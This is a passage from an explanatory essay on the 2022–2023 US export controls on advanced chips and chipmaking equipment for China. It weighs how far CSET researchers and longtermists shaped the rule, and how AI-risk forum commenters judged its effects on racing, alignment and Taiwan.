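The new equipment list is narrower than the fab controls. It contains eleven types of machine, all of which deposit thin layers of material, mostly metals such as cobalt and tungsten. It includes no lithography tools, although Khan and Flynn had wanted to begin with lithography. The limits on advanced fabs cover lithography tools under US jurisdiction, but the new foreign direct product rule for chips does not extend to a Dutch machine for an ordinary Chinese fab. BIS described its controls as unilateral and said it would replace them if an international export-control group adopted controls of its own.

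### American engineers

Chinese fabs could still buy foreign machines that US export rules do not cover, so the rule also restricts how "US persons" may help them. The term includes American companies, citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. Without a licence, they may not ship such a machine to a Chinese fab above the limits, arrange for someone else to ship it, or service it there.

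The restriction on servicing could affect a fab long before it needs new equipment. CSIS says chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's staff, who solve problems and make repairs on site. Khan and Flynn's forecast that China's advanced fabs would eventually close had depended on suppliers withdrawing this help.

BIS restricted people as well as goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to control American support for nuclear weapons, missiles and a few other purposes. Before the rule, these controls had generally applied only when the person knew what the help was for. BIS used the rule to notify all Americans that support for advanced Chinese fabs could contribute to such weapons, so they need a licence to provide it even if they cannot tell where the chips will end up.

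### Parts for Chinese-made machines

China's remaining option is to build its own chipmaking equipment. American exporters need a licence to supply anything they know Chinese companies will use to develop or produce such equipment. CSIS considers this the strongest American position in the supply chain, because without foreign components Chinese engineers would have to reproduce decades of work.

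This part of the rule also covers older technology than the fab controls do. It applies to parts for machines on several existing control lists, one of which includes lithography tools that print features just under 2,500 nm wide. A Chinese company therefore cannot freely import parts to build an old type of machine, even though a Chinese fab can import the finished machine to make old chips. Foreign-owned equipment makers in China do not get the case-by-case review that foreign-owned fabs do.

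The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought all this into force within two weeks. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the restrictions on Americans on 12 October, and the controls on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS did not ask for public comments first. It explained a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts. CSIS reports that Chinese companies had already begun stockpiling, buying far more equipment than they needed for expected demand.

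BIS expected the rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers. To limit disruption, it let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China until April 2023 if the chips were for customers elsewhere.

### How the A800 got through

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia soon began selling a version of the A100 in China, the A800, with the same computing speed but slower connections to other chips.

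| | Limit in October 2022 | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second at 16 bits | | 312 | 312 |
| Arithmetic score | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Data transfer, gigabytes per second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China in October 2022 | | Yes | No |
| Licence needed after the October 2023 revision | | Yes | Yes |

The A800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100, but its transfer rate was a third lower. Slower connections slow down a large cluster because the chips spend more time waiting for data. However, engineers can organise the work so that chips exchange less data, and the difference hardly matters for tasks that fit on one chip. The transfer limit had protected sales of gaming chips, but it also allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip for training AI models that was nearly as good as the one BIS had restricted.

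The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023 with a revision announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The revision dropped the limit on transfer rate and kept the limit on arithmetic, which the A800 exceeded with a score of 4,992. BIS also renamed the score "total processing performance" and defined it more precisely, because companies had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation".

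Without a transfer limit, designers could have tried to stay under the 4,800 threshold by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half, each small chip would have scored 2,496, and a buyer could have ordered twice as many. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that BIS added a test of performance density to prevent this. Performance density is the arithmetic score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Cutting a chip in half halves both its score and its area, so the density stays the same.

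Under the new formula, a chip needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a performance density of about 6.04, so if it were split into two chips, both would still need a licence. To get below the density limit, a designer would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive.

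The new formula also covered some powerful gaming chips that the transfer limit had left unrestricted. In response, BIS exempted consumer chips but required notification for a small number of high-end gaming models. Exporters of some other chips just below the main limits also had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether they needed a licence.

The 2022 chip controls depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have one delivered to a subsidiary in another country. The 2023 revision also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS left open the loophole that Khan had described in 2021, renting computing power over the internet, while it asked for comments on the issue. It made further changes to the controls from December 2024 on.

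### The official reasons

BIS gave three main reasons for the 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said that AI was improving the speed and accuracy of Chinese military planning, logistics and autonomous systems, with uses in radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. Its evidence included an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

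These reasons concern the Chinese state, but the chip controls apply to every company in China. BIS justified this by pointing to "military-civil fusion", a Chinese government strategy of removing barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces. The argument is that if an exporter cannot tell whether a civilian buyer will pass a chip on to the military, only a rule for the whole country will work.

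One public commenter on the rule wrote that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the full text of the revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that certain weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. The military argument for the controls is therefore strongest for supercomputers and weaker for the electronics inside most weapons. It applies to a commercial AI developer only if the developer's chips or models reach the military.

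BIS also denied that it was protecting American industry, and called its controls focused. CSIS, which broadly supports the reasoning behind the controls, describes them as "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. The descriptions differ partly in tone and partly because BIS names the military and surveillance uses it is targeting, while CSIS looks at which companies would lose their chips, suppliers or fabs.

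### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a broader reason in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security group. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

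The old approach, which NSCAI still followed in March 2021, allowed China to advance as long as the United States advanced too. Under Sullivan's standard, Chinese progress is a problem even if the gap stays the same. A fixed limit such as 14 nm therefore makes sense, because it does not loosen as the technology improves.

Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, and did not say how large a lead in AI models would follow or what the United States should do with it. He also praised the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and argued that export controls could not only prevent harm but also penalize adversaries and weaken their armies over time. BIS later cited the speech as an example of the administration announcing its policy in advance, and described the October 2022 controls as consistent with it.

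Neither the speech nor the 2022 rule mentions AI accidents, alignment or the loss of human control over AI. Both treat AI as a source of power for whoever has it, and they describe the danger as China using it effectively. They also don't suggest that a longer lead would give American developers time to work on safety, an argument that became common among people concerned about AI risk.

The 2023 revision comes slightly closer to the subject, but only because public commenters raised it. One commenter supported the controls, arguing that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world. BIS agreed. *Malicious Use* had described a similar worry about misuse in 2018. Another commenter expected China to face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI by every available route. BIS acknowledged the comment and responded by discussing human rights abuses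 and military-civil fusion.

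## How far did the research shape the rule?

Several White House officials who planned the October 2022 controls had earlier helped write the research on chip chokepoints. Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan all worked at CSET before joining the Biden administration in 2021. Some critics conclude that longtermists drove the policy. Officials who took part agree that the CSET group mattered a great deal, but they give other reasons for the controls. The rule also departs from some of CSET's most important advice.

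### From CSET to the White House

Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on government records. In *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy*, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) write that he oversaw technology policy for both the White House science office and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president.

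Matheny hired Buchanan under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Chris McGuire joined Chhabra's team from the State Department. He had led research at NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had set up the NSC technology directorate that Chhabra ran. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, he said he created it "from whole cloth" and saw chip controls as his own responsibility.

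The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the fullest account of what happened next. During the transition to Biden's presidency, the group already had instructions to begin work on equipment controls. By the summer of 2021, Chivvis and Hsia report, the directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and a committee of the most senior national security officials had approved it. A first plan was ready by late 2021, and Biden signed off on the controls by early 2022. Matheny therefore left after Biden had approved the controls but before BIS published the rule.

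The plan also came before the American controls on Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. The United States applied the rule to Russia in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. But the instructions given during the transition make it harder to say where the policy began, and The Wire China does not name the person who gave them. An incoming administration that already wanted controls would have had reason to hire people who had studied them, so these careers alone do not show that CSET's staff persuaded anyone.

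### Comparing the research with the rule

If the officials took their plan from the research, the two should resemble each other. They do on equipment, but much less on chips.

| | Research, 2019–2021 | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the equipment | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together | The United States alone, while talks continued |
| Equipment for advanced Chinese-owned fabs | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
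| Fabs in China with American or allied owners | Possible exemption | Case-by-case review |
| Threshold for logic chips | 45 nm (Khan and Flynn); 28 or 16 nm (Khan); 16 nm (NSCAI) | 16 or 14 nm |
| Lithography tools | First priority | Not on the new equipment list |
| Repair of machines already in China | Blocked through controls on technical data | Blocked through controls on Americans |
| AI chips for ordinary Chinese companies | Sales allowed, with reporting | Presumption of denial |
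| Foreign direct product rule for chips | Held back for major risks, or for bargaining | Used from the start |
| Renting computing power over the internet | Checks on large customers | Not covered |
| Aim | Keep China dependent on imported chips | The largest possible lead |

The rule matches the research most closely in its treatment of Chinese fabs, where BIS adopted two of Khan's ideas. Some machines are useful at many nodes, so a limit based on the machine does not work well. Khan had suggested refusing such machines to fabs at 16 nm and finer while allowing their sale to fabs that made older chips. He also observed that officials usually approved licences they reviewed case by case, so he wanted a presumption of denial for Chinese fabs.

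The shared threshold is weaker evidence of influence. It matched both a change in transistor design and the limit of what SMIC could mass-produce, so officials could have chosen it without reading anything from CSET.

By acting alone, the United States clearly departed from Khan's advice, but less than it seems. Three weeks after the rule, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said at an event held by the think tank CNAS that only American companies made the eleven or so types of machine on the new equipment list (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). Khan had wanted every producing country to join a control, and for these machines the United States was the only one. His condition was not met for the rest of the equipment in an advanced fab, because Japanese and Dutch companies also sold some of it.

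Estevez called the rule a "down payment" to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same expression in 2021, when he argued that controls on American machines would encourage the Dutch and Japanese to restrict lithography. This does not prove that Estevez borrowed the idea, because the phrase is common and he said the allies themselves kept asking for such a commitment. But both men saw American controls as a way to get joint ones. Officials also had reason not to wait for the allies, because talks were moving slowly and Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip.

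The ban on selling AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies is harder to reconcile with the research. Khan had warned that broad chip controls could irreparably harm the American industry. According to The Wire China, officials started with equipment and then extended the plan to AI chips.

Chivvis and Hsia explain why the officials went further. The NSC team assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. The team also thought China could soon combine enough older chips to match the computing power of newer ones. If so, staying two generations ahead would no longer keep China from training advanced models.

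Buchanan dates his own conviction to 2018–2020. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models improve with more computing power. Dario Amodei and others who later founded the AI company Anthropic had worked on it. Buchanan saw further evidence in the language model GPT-3, released in May 2020. That summer, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that US policy should pay less attention to data and more to computing power.

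Within the administration, the Treasury made the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology. Its officials thought China would catch up regardless, and that having American technology inside Chinese systems would give the United States leverage in negotiations over AI. They thought cutting off chips would only push China to make its own. Khan's case for continuing to sell chips was similar, but Khan, unlike the Treasury, thought equipment controls could hold China back. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the Treasury's view, while the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC, whose position Biden chose.

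Chhabra has since rejected the dependence argument. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, relying on American technology was "a bad bet" for China. He said China buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the American supplier. Buchanan said his own view was "always maximalist". Neither interview shows what Khan argued once he was in government.

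The rule's departures from CSET's papers are weak evidence about how much the centre's former staff influenced it. Officials can change their minds, and Buchanan had never fully shared the centre's preference for controlling only equipment. The chip ban contradicts Khan's published advice, but it follows from a belief Buchanan already held when he entered government, that computing power decides how quickly AI advances.

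### What the officials say they wanted

Estevez said in October 2022 that the controls were "purely about national security", and gave the same kind of military and human-rights reasons as the rule. When an analyst asked whether he had considered the damage to China's economy, he said the damage could be a factor but national security would override it. He said nobody had told him to balance the controls against trade.

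Buchanan similarly says that the official case for the rule rested on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the chips, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. This account of the policy's justification leaves open what he and his colleagues expected AI to become.

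Chhabra said that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that weapons modelling was the easiest reason for people to understand. He said that supercomputers do use advanced chips to model nuclear weapons, but not at a scale that export controls would really affect. BIS had put weapons design first among its reasons for the rule. If Chhabra is right, the published reasons were true but left out much of what the planners cared about.

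This weakens one reply to the critics, that the officials must have had military motives because they gave military reasons. But it does not show that they were secretly motivated by fear of an AI catastrophe. Chhabra mainly worried that Chinese technology companies would pass their AI to the army and the intelligence services, much as they already supplied cloud computing and cybersecurity. Buchanan says that in 2021 he expected AI to affect cyber operations and competition with China, and to keep improving as developers used more computing power.

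The word "transformative" can obscure this difference. People who study AI risk often use it for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Chivvis and Hsia describe a broader belief in the Biden administration that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology would all transform societies and benefit the countries that had them first. Most officials could accept this view without expecting machines to surpass human intelligence.

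Chivvis and Hsia also report that Biden officials saw restrictions as a way to win the race to AGI. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also says that concern about AGI was part of the reason for the controls. But it says that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the month after the rule. In any case, someone who wants to reach AGI before China does not necessarily want to slow down and make it safe.

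Both ChinaTalk interviews took place three years after the rule, when the success of language models had made early attention to them look wise. Chhabra was by then head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports export controls. Buchanan's 2020 article is better evidence that the belief in computing power predated the policy.

### Earlier measures against Chinese chip companies

The US government began restricting Chinese companies' access to chips before anyone from CSET joined it. In 2019, the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List. In *The Missing Chips*, Bown (2021) describes this as an attempt to deprive Huawei of inputs, especially semiconductors, and notes that it was unusual for the administration to choose export controls over financial sanctions. He calls the approach clumsy because even chips designed by American companies are often made abroad.

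Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that the first Huawei controls were "humbling" for the administration. Companies argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. Officials closed that gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule. The administration also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced machines.

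The Dutch decision on those machines dates from 2019, before CSET's main proposal, and Khan and Flynn praised it as "a commendable start to our suggested approach". They were recommending that governments extend an existing policy.

McGuire told The Wire China that researchers had found a chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown that "we had the regulatory tools" to use it. Sullivan also credited Trump's team, saying in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that it had started the technology restrictions and that Biden's team had "built it out into a full strategy".

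Evidence that American technology was helping the Chinese military, such as the Intel chips bought through shell companies, added to the pressure. Chivvis and Hsia report that the Pentagon was worried about how fast the Chinese military was catching up. The subject was still topical in November 2022, when a podcast episode introduced in *Export Controls for AI* (Schneider 2022) discussed whether the United States had inadvertently helped China build better missiles.

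CSET was not the only think tank to support the general idea of working with allies to restrict chip technology, or to warn against acting alone. In April 2020, the month Khan and Flynn published their paper, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) used the chip industry to argue that democracies needed a new approach to exports of advanced technology. ITIF (2020), an innovation policy think tank, advised against unilateral controls and called for joint ones among countries that make chips.

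The rule also had support from both parties in Congress, and Republicans asked for more. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, influenced its timing. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The plan had existed for months by then, so the exercises cannot explain its contents.

Given these causes, some tougher controls on Chinese chipmaking would probably have come without CSET. They explain the ban on AI chips less well. The measures against Huawei and SMIC targeted particular companies, and the Dutch decision concerned one kind of machine. None of them required the government to ban AI chip sales to a whole country.

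An American government can be tough on China and still sell it AI chips. In 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the other departments and the White House overruled it. In August 2025, the second Trump administration reversed its own ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15% of the revenue from sales to China. Sullivan said he had expected the semiconductor controls to continue and was somewhat surprised. By then the administration had cut much of the NSC's staff, and former officials told The Wire China that technology policy depended on the president's wishes. A president who wanted a trade deal might have made the same choice with a full staff, so the reversal doesn't show how much the staff cuts mattered.

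### The claim that longtermists drove the policy

Jacob Davis, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made the strongest claim about longtermist influence. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), he wrote that public documents showed longtermists to be "key players" in Biden's decision. He went further a year later in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing that the controls gave every indication of being "carefully directed" by CSET. Davis calls CSET aligned with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many longtermists.

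Davis pointed out that CSET was funded by Open Philanthropy and that some White House officials had written about export controls while working there. He inferred that these officials shaped the rule. Later reporting largely supports this, since interviews by The Wire China and by Chivvis and Hsia put the same people at the centre of the planning.

His claim that CSET itself directed the controls is less convincing, because an institution directing the policy would hardly have published work that questioned it. In 2022, while its former staff were preparing a unilateral rule, the centre published advice against unilateral equipment controls. A month after the rule came out, CSET fellows Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang discussed their paper on whether the government's goals for such controls were clear.

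In a 2025 article in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traced the controls to compute governance, which he linked to researchers concerned with AI safety, and to a wider enthusiasm for chokepoints among American policymakers. He gave these ideas more weight than longtermism itself. He wrote that former CSET officials in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking".

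Buchanan's recollections partly support this. He said Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" and listened to them when few people in government cared about AI. But Sullivan had created the technology directorate and wanted the United States to lead in several technologies. It is hard to tell how much his staff changed his mind and how much they gave him a way to do what he already wanted.

Members of the effective altruism movement argued about Davis's first article on their online forum, under the heading *Linkpost: Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. One commenter accepted that CSET was a major contributor to the controls, and thought that whether this was good probably depended on one's views about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Others objected to Davis calling Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired NSCAI, a longtermist. They thought Schmidt saw AI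 as a powerful and dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its rivals. Another commenter replied that if people do harm in the name of AI risk, longtermism deserves some of the blame, whatever those people call themselves.

The argument about Schmidt matters because the strong claim depends on more than one longtermist having been near the policy. Matheny fits that description best, since he had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at the Future of Humanity Institute. The case is weaker for Buchanan, who had worked on cyber operations before he turned to AI, and for McGuire, who came from the State Department through a commission that Congress had created. Carrick Flynn had also worked at the institute and helped write CSET's main chokepoint paper, but the accounts of the White House team do not mention him.

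Critics also point to financial ties. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which is supported by the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz suggested that outside AI fellows were shaping federal policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

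Matheny recommended equipment controls in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so a wish to help the company cannot explain the original research. The investment could have affected what officials did later, but the Examiner offers no evidence that it did, and acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Transformer argues more broadly that donors and technology companies shaped Biden's AI policy, and discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

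Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for founding CSET also count against the idea that it paid for this result. In 2019 it hoped the centre would temper officials' pursuit of technological superiority, but in 2022 officials from the centre helped turn "as large of a lead as possible" into policy.

### Analysis, people and motive

The best-supported conclusion is that people central to the rule came from CSET. Government records confirm which posts they held and when, and officials from different departments independently describe the same small group. This does not mean that CSET was in command, since the group needed Sullivan's backing and Biden's approval and worked with officials from elsewhere, such as McGuire and Estevez.

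CSET also supplied analysis, mainly about chipmaking equipment. According to Chivvis and Hsia, McGuire and Chhabra led the government's own study of chokepoints, and research by CSET and NSCAI countered the Treasury's objection that China would make its own chips. Evidence from AI companies that computing power improves models influenced the ban on AI chips more than CSET's analysis did. Buchanan and his colleagues drew the policy conclusion themselves, against CSET's published advice.

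The evidence that longtermism motivated the rule is weak. It is mostly Matheny's career, CSET's funding and a few passages about unsafe AI development in Khan's 2021 brief. No official has said publicly that the purpose was to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the known arguments inside the government were about Chinese military power, the American lead and the cost to industry. People who held longtermist views might have kept them out of those arguments because military reasons were easier to explain. The internal strategy paper of 2021 could show whether AI accidents or loss of control came up at all.

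## How did people working on AI risk react to the rule?

On 14 October 2022, a week after the rule came out, the researcher Stephen Clare asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how it would affect the risk of a global catastrophe. Posting as poppinfresh (2022), he took the account of the controls in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* largely from CSIS. He asked three sets of questions and did not claim to know the answers.

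Clare first asked whether Chinese AI would ever catch up with American AI, and if so, whether that would happen before or after very powerful systems arrived. He could not tell whether the controls would hold China back for years or for decades, and thought they might eventually produce a strong Chinese industry independent of the West. He also asked how the controls would affect the risk of war. Cutting trade might make conflict more likely because countries that trade less lose less by fighting, although Clare found the evidence that trade keeps the peace surprisingly mixed. If the most dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, delaying that moment could make war less likely. Finally, he asked whether the dispute over chips would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on climate change, pandemics and space.

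A user called aogara had already covered the news on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worried about AI write. In *US restricts GPU sales to China*, aogara (2022) expected slower AI progress in China to be good for safety, but was concerned that the United States might lose influence it would need later. Most of the early views come from these two threads. The commenters were a small, self-selected group, and many gave no overall verdict.

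| Participant, October 2022 | What they expected from the rule | Overall view of its effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Great damage to Chinese AI and chipmaking, little elsewhere | Not stated |
| aogara | A delay of a few years for China, less American influence, more risk of war | Undecided |
| gwern | Possible collapse of China's chip industry, more danger to Taiwan | Leaned towards good |
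| Thomas Kwa | Fewer developers in the running, perhaps more conflict | Undecided |
| Geoffrey Miller | A stronger Chinese push into AI | Worried |
| Sharmake | Little that matters in the long term | Bad |

The most popular reply to Clare came from Wei Dai, a cryptographer. He was impressed that someone in government had worked out how to hurt the Chinese AI and chip industries while sparing the rest of the economy, and contrasted this with American policy on COVID and energy. He did not say whether the rule would make AI safer, so the votes for his comment are poor evidence that readers welcomed it for safety reasons.

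Charles He warned readers not to take talk of "transformative" AI as a sign that the government shared their concerns. Companies had used the word even for projects like one at Zillow, a property company that used algorithms to buy and resell houses.

### Would American developers be more careful?

Much of the case for the rule depended on American companies being safer developers than Chinese ones. A LessWrong commenter broke the argument into three claims. The first was that an American group was more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, because some influential Americans took it seriously and almost nobody in China did. The second was that slowing China would make an American group more likely to reach AGI first, or leave more time for alignment work to spread to China. The third was that export controls could slow China.

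The third claim was the easiest to check. Sceptics pointed to CodeGeeX, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which its developers had trained on 1,536 Huawei processors. Each processor could in theory perform 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the training took about 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days, so it used at most about 10²⁴ operations. The real total was lower, because chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, but the upper limit was large enough to worry people who had thought China depended on Nvidia. Wei Dai replied that TSMC had made the Huawei processors, and that the new rule would stop it from making such chips for China. CodeGeeX was therefore weak evidence that China could train large models without foreign chipmakers.

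A user called ofer challenged the first claim, asking aogara what evidence there was that the Chinese government cared less about existential risk from AI than the American government did, or than whichever administration followed in 2025. The user also asked which of the two governments was better placed to regulate AI companies.

aogara conceded that the answer was unclear and moved the argument from governments to companies. OpenAI and DeepMind had both invested in safety, and the rule helped them relative to Chinese developers. American officials would also be easier to persuade, since most people who argued about AI risk did so in English. aogara knew of no major Chinese group that professed to care about the problem. Two hours later, ofer named one: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose principles of 2019 call for research on the risks of superintelligence and for cooperation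 to avoid a "malicious AI race". A statement of principles is thin evidence of how a developer will behave, but so was aogara's unfamiliarity with the Chinese debate.

The commenter with the three claims later withdrew part of the first one after learning of Concordia Consulting, a Chinese AI safety organisation led by Brian Tse. This also changed the commenter's conclusion. If bad relations between the two countries slow the spread of alignment work in China, the controls do some harm to AI safety, which they were supposed to help. Someone else replied that persuading Chinese officials could also backfire, because they might accept that AGI was important but not that it was dangerous.

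Thomas Kwa took neither side. He thought the rule mattered for alignment because it would reduce the number of competitors and make an American AGI more likely, but he added that American developers "might be more or less careful" than Chinese ones. He raised these points to show that the rule had both good and bad effects, and he did not say that the good ones were larger.

### How soon would powerful AI arrive?

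aogara also saw that the value of the controls depended on timing. Like Khan, aogara regarded chip sales as a source of leverage over China, and thought the ban gave up a chance to use it to demand safety standards. For aogara, people who expected to wait a long time for dangerous AI should care more about keeping the influence, and people who expected it soon should care more about the delay.

*Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a guide written for AI safety advocates in early 2025, says its writer had met "a lot of confused attitudes" towards the controls among people who care about AI safety. It also cites Jeff Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy. He thinks that if AI does not greatly change society within ten years, the controls will only have split the supply chains, antagonised China and removed a means of bargaining.

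Short timelines can also count against the controls. After the second Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the forum user alesziegler asked why so many people they respected thought the decision was bad for humanity. The user argued that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an immediate international pause, and that competition between the United States and China is probably the main obstacle to one. Easing the controls might make a pause easier to negotiate. The user thought the case for keeping the controls was stronger if superintelligence was a century away.

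Ding and alesziegler draw opposite lessons from the possibility that powerful AI is near. A short timeline would make a head start more valuable to a country that wants to get there first, and an agreement more valuable to one that wants everybody to stop. A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not settle whether the United States should try to get there first or try to get everybody to stop.

### A Chinese AI or an uncontrolled one

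Sharmake thought the argument about American and Chinese values missed the main danger, because it hardly matters whose values the developers of an advanced AI hold if nobody can control it. aogara gave the difference in values more weight, calling democratic values much better for the world and expressing fear of long-term authoritarianism, but did not think the difference was worth a world war.

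People on LessWrong had the same disagreement about what China should do. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who expects AI to keep improving as developers use more compute, thought China would be giving up the future if it accepted the embargo. By that reasoning, Chinese leaders should spend whatever it took to catch up, as the United States had done to build the atomic bomb. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that anyone who expected more compute to produce uncontrollable AI should not criticise China for staying out of the race.

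Another participant explained why a government might race anyway. If alignment is extremely difficult, Western companies will probably build a fatal AI whatever China does. If it is easier, the country with the most powerful AI will dominate the world. Investing in AI looks like the better choice in both cases. The participant noted that this argument overlooks the possibility that an arms race could itself make alignment harder. The same reasoning applies to both Washington and Beijing, and if both governments follow it, neither has a reason to slow down.

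In late 2024, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that pushing for an arms race was wrong even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. Another replied that many supporters of a race regard an AI aligned with the Chinese government's values as about as bad as an AI that nobody controls, so a 5% chance is not enough to make them oppose a race.

A simple inequality shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose racing adds *p* to the chance of an uncontrolled AI and takes *q* off the chance of a Chinese-controlled one, and suppose the Chinese-controlled AI would be *b* times as bad. Racing does more good than harm only if

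*b* × *q* > *p*

If *p* is 5% and the two outcomes are equally bad, racing has to reduce the chance of a Chinese-controlled AI by more than 5 percentage points. If the Chinese-controlled AI is only a tenth as bad, racing has to reduce that chance by more than 50 points. The discussion also included an argument for the one-tenth figure, on the grounds that Chinese values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good experiences.

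### Taiwan and Beijing's response

gwern's first comment, written within days of the rule, was the most alarmed. ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American citizens at Chinese chip firms had stopped work. gwern feared that bankruptcies would spread from one company to the next until China had to rebuild the industry almost from nothing. China would then gain less from leaving TSMC's factories in Taiwan intact, and if it invaded within ten years, historians might date the turning point to that week.

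An attack that destroyed TSMC would also set back AI development everywhere, by years and possibly decades. When someone asked whether the controls were good for existential risk, gwern leaned towards yes, because they slowed developers who paid even less attention to safety than everyone else. But gwern also thought the rule might help to start a war, and expected the harm to peace and human welfare to be "exorbitant". Of the participants who gave a verdict in 2022, gwern most clearly approved of the rule on grounds of AI risk.

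aogara was less willing to accept that price. The controls "definitely" increased the chance of war, in aogara's view, because they prepared the United States for one. Taiwan was very important to defend, but it was probably better to lose it than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1%.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, worried that the rule would lead China to put more talent and money into AI over time. He thought the Chinese government would see from the rule that the United States considered AI central to future power and believed the two countries were in an arms race. Miller said he was far from an expert on China, but he had taught online classes at a Chinese university, where many students treated learning about AI as something of a patriotic duty.

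gwern had likewise expected Beijing to increase its chip subsidies, and was surprised to find no large rescue after five weeks. One possible explanation was that President Xi Jinping, who had clashed with Chinese software companies, did not think advanced chips mattered much. Then, on 13 December, Reuters reported that China was preparing a package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion). Opinions differed on how much the money could achieve. One commenter put the chance that China would have a world-leading fab within ten years at less than 1%, and within twenty years at less than 5%, whatever it spent.

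### The argument over the Jacobin article

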